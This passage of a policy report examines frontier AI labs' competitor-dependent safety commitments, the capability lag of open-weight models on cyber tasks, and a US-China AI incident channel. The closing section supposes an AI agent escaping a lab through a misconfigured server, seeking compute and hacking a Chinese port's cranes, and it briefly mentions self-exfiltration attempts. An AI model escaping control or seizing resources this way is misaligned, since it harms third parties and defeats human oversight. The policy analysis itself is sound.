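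The model by Armstrong and colleagues is a good reason to worry about a close race between many hostile developers, but its percentages are not forecasts, and it does not justify rivals hiding everything from each other. The information in the model is about capability, so it doesn't cover what happens when rivals can inspect each other's safeguards. Teams in the model race only once and can't sign agreements or punish cheating. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real developer in third place could also release a dangerous system. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium.

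### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy under this kind of pressure. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready.

The promise included an exception from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception widened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, required much less, and an ordinary competitor could meet its condition. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds,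 or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to act.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the pause commitment. Anthropic gave two reasons besides the difficulty of acting alone. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The second was that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

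Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference can be large. For a model that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry protect such models well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

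Anthropic can still defend a risky decision by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on that argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the decision.

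An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
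| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies until the model is "highly capable", which is a demanding standard. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress.

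Anthropic's promises don't cover the hardest case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and only one of the rivals is careful. Anthropic has no lead, so its promise to delay as a leader doesn't apply. It doesn't have to match the careful rival either, because the other one can't make a case for safety. A single reckless developer is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, as is one whose practices nobody can see. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but outsiders cannot hold it to that.

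### The equivalent clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clause dates from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

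Critics attacked the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but its trigger is an actual release, which outsiders can usually see. Anthropic's 2024 clause required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold.

The same framework also committed OpenAI to pausing development at the "Critical" risk level, and in August 2026 OpenAI at least partly did so. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had classed its unreleased Astra model as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The pause was far from complete, since some Astra training continued under stricter security, but OpenAI did not use competitors' behaviour as an excuse to skip it.

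In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The corresponding paragraph in version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, no longer includes that warning. The company now considers competitors as part of its ordinary test of whether a risk is acceptable. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, it can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

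For risks from AI that automates AI research, the corresponding list of deployment considerations doesn't mention other companies' models. That makes sense if misuse risks overlap and accidents are more independent. The rule on protecting model weights is looser, because for both kinds of risk it lets Google DeepMind accept security that matches what others apply to comparable models. A low industry standard could therefore become a reason to keep security low.

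OpenAI attaches more conditions to its clause than Google DeepMind does to this comparison, and Anthropic has the most elaborate procedure for approving one. But each company judges for itself what its competitors are doing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and the same criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

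### The case for and against Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came round to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the commitment but used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly, which they think was the best choice. They also point out that Anthropic weakened none of its existing safeguards. Its new Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and such models can be dangerous before any public release.

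Williams and Freund still list serious drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits a high risk and defends going ahead probably won't. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may copy the retreat without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also still largely evaluates itself. It could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. And if collective action is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

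Their defence works well for the old pause commitment, because a promise the company would have abandoned when it mattered protected nobody and may have reassured people who should have been worried. The defence works less well for what replaced that commitment. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. For future safeguards, it now starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

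The old and new rules would produce similar results if everyone knew what rivals were doing. When nobody knows, the new rule lets the company proceed without the safeguards that the old rule kept in place. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the default will decide many cases. Losing the old default seems worse than losing the pause commitment itself.

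### Who goes first?

Suppose two developers each promise to hold back once they have strong evidence that the other is doing so. Both would keep that promise if they held back, but they would also keep it if they raced, because neither would have seen the evidence yet. A conditional commitment of this kind therefore allows cooperation but doesn't by itself lead either developer to begin holding back.

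Evidence about a rival can encourage restraint only if developers prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each developer values joint restraint at 3, a joint race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, holding back is the better choice whenever the other developer is more than 50% likely to do the same, so good evidence can change the decision. If racing alone is worth 4, racing is always better, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about the rival won't change that, so the developers need penalties or some expectation of future dealings.

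Anthropic's wording sets a standard far above a 50% chance. It requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, and confidence about all of them together falls quickly as their number grows. If a company is 90% sure of each of five competitors, and the five cases are independent, it is only 59% sure of all five.

A developer can get around this dependence by taking a small step that doesn't require the others to act. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry needed to pace its development. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with its general direction, but agreeing required very little of them. A smaller promise in the essay was more useful than this agreement. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic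 was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

Conditional cooperation might begin this way. One company committed to a modest step, a rival said it would do the same, and the evaluators could eventually produce some of the evidence that larger promises require. But this does not show that a rival would match a six-month delay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that refusing would show the whole episode to be a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

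Explicit agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies on 18 September. They claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown largely through the public exchange of 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman thought the companies could begin without one. Two weeks before the suit, state lawmakers had asked all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). This is almost exactly what the plaintiffs object to.

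The lawsuit may well fail, and a waiver could remove the problem among American companies, but it would do nothing about rivals elsewhere. Berkowitz saw no comparable moment in China, so a company whose promise depends on every competitor still lacks the evidence it needs about developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. How long American companies can wait for that evidence depends on how quickly those developers catch up.

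## How quickly dangerous capabilities reach other developers

Capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and appearing in another developer's model. When a careful developer restricts a dangerous model, the lag limits how long the restriction can keep the model's dangerous capabilities from everyone else. Researchers have measured the lag best for offensive cyber ability (skill at breaking into computer systems), where recent estimates range from about four to seven months.

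### How to measure the lag

Most estimates of how quickly capabilities spread compare open-weight models with closed ones. Some developers of closed models may catch up sooner than open-weight developers do, but once the weights of a capable model are public, anyone with suitable hardware has the capability.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open model's lag by counting back from its release to the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then, and an open model might take much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

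Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same kind of comparison for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it used only a few. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

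Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. At that pace, a developer four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. Newer models have since exceeded the projected task lengths.

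### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Before the company published the weights, AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

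*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of result, which lets an attacker hijack the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and K3's safeguards didn't interfere.

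The very large difference in scores may represent only a few months of progress. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 came out three months later, so a lag of four to seven months would put it level with models from just before those jumps.

Moonshot released a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's new cyber ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the three test networks. In Doing Life, the model starts inside a small corporate network with ordinary protections. In the advanced version of Doing Life, it starts outside the network,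 and the machines are better protected. Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness and no known way in.

| Test network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; average progress, step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 attempts succeeded; average progress, step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 succeeded | None of 10 succeeded; the best reached step 21 of 23 |
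| Zero Energy | None of 12 succeeded | None of 12 succeeded |

These samples are far too small to rank the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the model that succeeded in three of ten attempts, and 3% to 56% for the one that succeeded in two. Average progress is better evidence that the models are similar, because it also includes the failed attempts. The result on Zero Energy is clearer, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into that network in every run they completed.

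AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. This compares raw ability fairly but understates the practical difference for an attacker, because Anthropic monitors Mythos customers and blocks dangerous requests, whereas K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the first network and $420 on the advanced one, both trivial sums for a criminal group.

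The simulated networks had no human defenders, and nothing happened when a model set off an alert. Real companies may be much harder to attack. AISI also didn't retest turning software flaws into working attacks, the skill at which K3 had done worst in July. K3.1 Pro may have caught up with Mythos 5 at moving through a weakly defended network but still be well behind at exploiting software flaws.

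### Other tests give other lags

Epoch AI tracks several of these lags in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and CAISI and the developers themselves have published estimates too.

| Ability and date | Who estimated it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | About 4 months |
| General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
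| General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, same release | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by at least two months. One is DeepSeek's own, from its technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes. The difference could come from DeepSeek favouring its own model or from the choice of tests. Similarly, Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months in October and AISI's result in December don't show that the cyber lag shrank in between, because the two organisations tested different models on different tasks.

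There is also no good reason to assume that the cyber figures apply to biological weapons or to AI that automates AI research. AISI warns against extending its July result to other capabilities. The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

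### How other developers catch up

Developers can arrive at the same capability through independent research, sometimes without aiming for it. The hacking ability of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro rose steadily as the company did more post-training. Maier writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but the security tasks seem to cast doubt on that. Still, training a model to be excellent at programming will probably also make it fairly good at hacking.

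Published methods save a follower some of that research. Moonshot released K3's weights with a technical report, according to TechInformed, so a follower can both study how the company built the model and start from the model itself.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which can be much cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. A restricted release makes this harder because fewer people can collect the outputs, and safeguards may make it harder too. The Decoder suggested in July that distillation might explain why K3 lagged so far behind on hacking, since a model cannot learn from answers that the stronger model refuses to give. This is plausible, but K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can close much of the gap with its own reinforcement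 learning. Moonshot has published too little about its training data for outsiders to tell how much distillation contributed to either model.

Theft is the fastest route. Someone who steals a model's weights needs no research, so the lag falls to the time it takes to copy the files. Restricting who may buy access to a model does nothing to prevent theft, and Anthropic concedes that no company can currently secure its weights against the most capable state hackers.

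More computing power also helps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing spent on post-training, and Moonshot took only 14 weeks to get from one to the other. But followers can often match leaders with far less computing than the leaders used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability. xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scored 147 but used perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 80 times as many. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and the scores have wide margins of error. Even if the true ratio is much smaller, rules based on training compute can miss a model about as capable as one they cover. Grok 4 is above both the European and the Californian thresholds, and Kimi K2.5 is below both.

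### What a few months buy

Anthropic began restricting access to Mythos models in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, and launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Mythos 5 followed in June, and the weights of K3.1 Pro were released in November. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 therefore had about five months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable model. Those with access to Mythos Preview had about seven months, if it could already do most of what Mythos 5 can. Epoch AI describes the improvement between the two on cyber benchmarks as modest.

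Moonshot would have needed some time to catch up even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everybody, although perhaps less, because it could have trained on the outputs. By restricting access, Anthropic controlled who could use the capability in the meantime.

Sceptics doubt that this was worth much, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its general release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic claims about Mythos. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private and could refuse requests or ban users, so its release is weak evidence about what happens when a similar model lacks those protections.

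Whether five months is enough depends mostly on how long repairs take. A company that updates its software automatically may need only days once a fix exists, while a factory with twenty-year-old machines may never install one. Publishing a fix can also endanger users who haven't received it yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders then have to worry about the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which a long capability lag doesn't change.

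Defenders also need access to the closed model. The American order of June 2026 cut off even allied governments, so a foreign bank or hospital that relied on Anthropic's models lost some of its time to prepare. Restricted release works best when it separates likely attackers from likely defenders, and nationality is a poor way to tell them apart.

Cyber defence is probably one of the easier cases, because people can repair software. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, defenders would need better screening of DNA orders, stocks of protective equipment and perhaps new vaccines, and five months would rarely be enough. If a model can automate AI research, it is hard to say what the equivalent of a repair would be. A short delay could still give a government time to decide what to do, but it wouldn't make the capability safe to release.

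### Why an open release cannot be reversed

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards or making it more capable. K3 looked fairly weak next to the American models in July, yet K3.1 Pro, built on the same base, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Moonshot did that work itself, but any organisation with enough chips and expertise could have started from K3's public weights. A test before an open release therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model will be able to do. The developer of a closed model can test each new version before releasing it.

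AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this filtering. The filtering doubled the failure rate but left a very capable model. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 already includes the effect of the filtering.

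The company also stated a principle that open releases should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Although Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments, this principle restrains it and gives the leading developers some influence over its open releases. If they kept a dangerous capability out of their public models for another six months, Moonshot would have to wait too, as long as it kept to its principle. But each new public release by the leading developers raises the limit on what Moonshot can release, whether or not defenders have caught up.

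There are still good reasons to publish weights, including privacy and research access. AISI points out that users also get a model that no provider can change or discontinue. In June, for example, Anthropic switched off two models for all users. Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps small security teams as well as criminals. In July, AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its ranges cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

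These benefits support releasing most models openly, but they are a weaker argument against delaying a dangerous one. A developer that holds a model back today can publish it next spring and still give users nearly all the same benefits, but it can't take back weights it published too early. Developers may face another such decision soon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the December 2026 capabilities of the best closed models during 2027, and those closed models include the OpenAI models that broke into Zero Energy.

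## Sharing warnings and test results between rival states

If dangerous capabilities reach other developers within months, governments have good reason to warn each other quickly about accidents and threats. They can do this without agreeing to limit anything, which makes it one of the easier kinds of coordination to start. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have published very little about how it will work.

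### Four kinds of information

A government can notify another of an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's computers. Doing so mainly protects the sender from being misunderstood, since a government that traces an attack to American servers might otherwise assume that the US government ordered it. However, the sender has to admit an embarrassing failure and may reveal what its model can do. The receiver needs little trust in the sender if it can see some of the damage for itself, but a lot if everything happened inside a laboratory.

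Testing methods are the tasks, questions and software for finding out whether a model is dangerous. A government that shares them gets comparable results from abroad, and a rival may catch a dangerous model before releasing it. This requires little trust, because the receiver can run a test and judge it for itself. But a detailed test for biological weapons partly lists the steps that matter in making them, and a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass.

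Knowledge of threats and weaknesses includes who is attacking, which tricks get past a model's safeguards, and which software has flaws. Hospitals in Ohio and Hunan may run the same software, so both countries can gain from one repair. However, an unrepaired flaw can also be used in an attack, so a country that discloses one has to trust the other to fix it rather than exploit it, at least until a repair is available.

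The hardest information for a government to share is how capable its own AI models are. Describing its unreleased models honestly might stop a rival from racing against an imaginary lead. But it might also reveal that the government's lead is small, which makes everyone less careful in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The rival would also need a great deal of trust in the description, since a government could exaggerate to intimidate or understate to reassure. The United States would also give away more than China, since outsiders can already examine China's open-weight models.

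### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular dialogue followed. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after the summit, but announced few details.

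The two sides gave very different reasons for talking. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators argued the Americans wanted a summit because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations attribute the talks to the strength of the speaker's own country, and neither helps much in predicting how long the talks will last.

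On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the new AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks.

In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

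The two governments published the summit's results on 25 and 26 September. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh item. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

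In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted each side to give prompt notice of serious incidents involving its own models. The governments would also exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle alerts. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. According to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* (2026), Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

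Of the four kinds of information, Bessent described incident notices and testing methods. He did not offer to share information about software flaws or the state of American capabilities, the two kinds that require the most trust.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not define them. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding about military decisions. Neither government has put that understanding in writing.

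### Comparing the two governments' accounts

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", a term both sides agreed to use | "AI" in the September text |
| Next session of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
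| Guardrails discussed in Shenzhen | Agreed, but not defined | Not mentioned; Xi called for communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned; Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts, which are almost identical apart from the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, although the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is probably harmless, but because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary model didn't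 qualify.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention guardrails, military decisions or the incident channel. A longer Chinese version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), doesn't either, but it reports that Trump proposed closer cooperation on "super intelligence", in a list with farm products and energy. These accounts also don't mention a second session of the dialogue, although China's commerce ministry had promised one before the end of November.

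Bessent's wording leaves the military understanding unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the operation meets the second standard because a human launched it, but it arguably fails the first. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

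An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It too had no means of checking compliance, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither could later deny having made it.

The incident channel has bigger gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Nobody has said how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it, how soon it must do so, or whether the receiving government may share the warning with companies or allies.

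It is also odd that the two countries' trade negotiators run the dialogue. Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, explains that it is part of the economic and trade consultations that Bessent and He lead. Senior officials who meet often therefore oversee it, but the Treasury doesn't test AI models, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The two militaries are separately negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication, so an AI accident that looks like a military attack could fall under either arrangement or neither.

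### What the hotline and the nuclear convention settled

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The following June, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum to set up a direct line. Officials sent written messages by teleprinter instead of speaking by telephone, which reduced the danger of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. The memorandum specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio link, and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

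The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the area, because Soviet commanders could see the planes but didn't know their purpose. An incident notice would similarly explain an escaped AI agent's activity to a rival state that had detected it.

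But the hotline memorandum does not require anyone to send a warning or answer one. The United States has had this problem with China. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline also connects leaders who already know they have a crisis, whereas the first people to know about an AI accident will probably be a few engineers at a private company.

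The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better model for those cases because it creates a duty to warn. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

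The convention also requires a warning to include what the state knows about the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and development, the characteristics of the release, and any protective measures. The state must update its warning and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer requests for more information. Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA's is open around the clock.

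A state can still avoid reporting an accident, because it decides for itself whether the accident is significant enough for other states to require a report, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility and no government ever reported an accident.

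Scientists could at least detect the ruthenium. Workers at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. If an AI model tries to copy itself out of a laboratory and its developer stops it, nothing crosses a border for foreign instruments to detect. A duty to report such events would depend much more on honesty, or on inspections.

### A hypothetical incident

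Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes through a badly configured server. The agent looks for more computing power and breaks into a firm that runs cranes in the port of Ningbo. The cranes stop for three hours before the American company's engineers notice the unusual traffic and shut the agent down.

The company is the first to decide whether the incident is serious, and American law might not require it to report quickly. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An escape that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give an operator of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant cyber incident. Washington could therefore learn that there had been an accident days after Beijing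 learned that somebody in America had attacked a port.

Once the company tells the government, an official has to decide whether to warn China. It would be better to base that decision on whether the agent reached foreign systems and whether a foreign government could mistake this for a deliberate attack. Waiting for proof of severe damage would defeat the purpose of a warning. The Ningbo case meets both conditions, even if the cranes are working again.

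The notice could be short. The Americans would give the time of the escape, confirm that no American agency had directed the agent, list the internet addresses it had used, and state whether it was still running. They would also tell the Chinese side what to block or repair. They would not need to hand over the model, describe its other abilities or explain how their test environment works.

Speed matters more than completeness in a first notice, because an agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. A useful notice would go out within an hour or two of the official's decision, mark any unconfirmed facts, and promise an update that evening. The nuclear convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" would be too vague, whereas a fixed deadline would at least make it obvious when a government was late.

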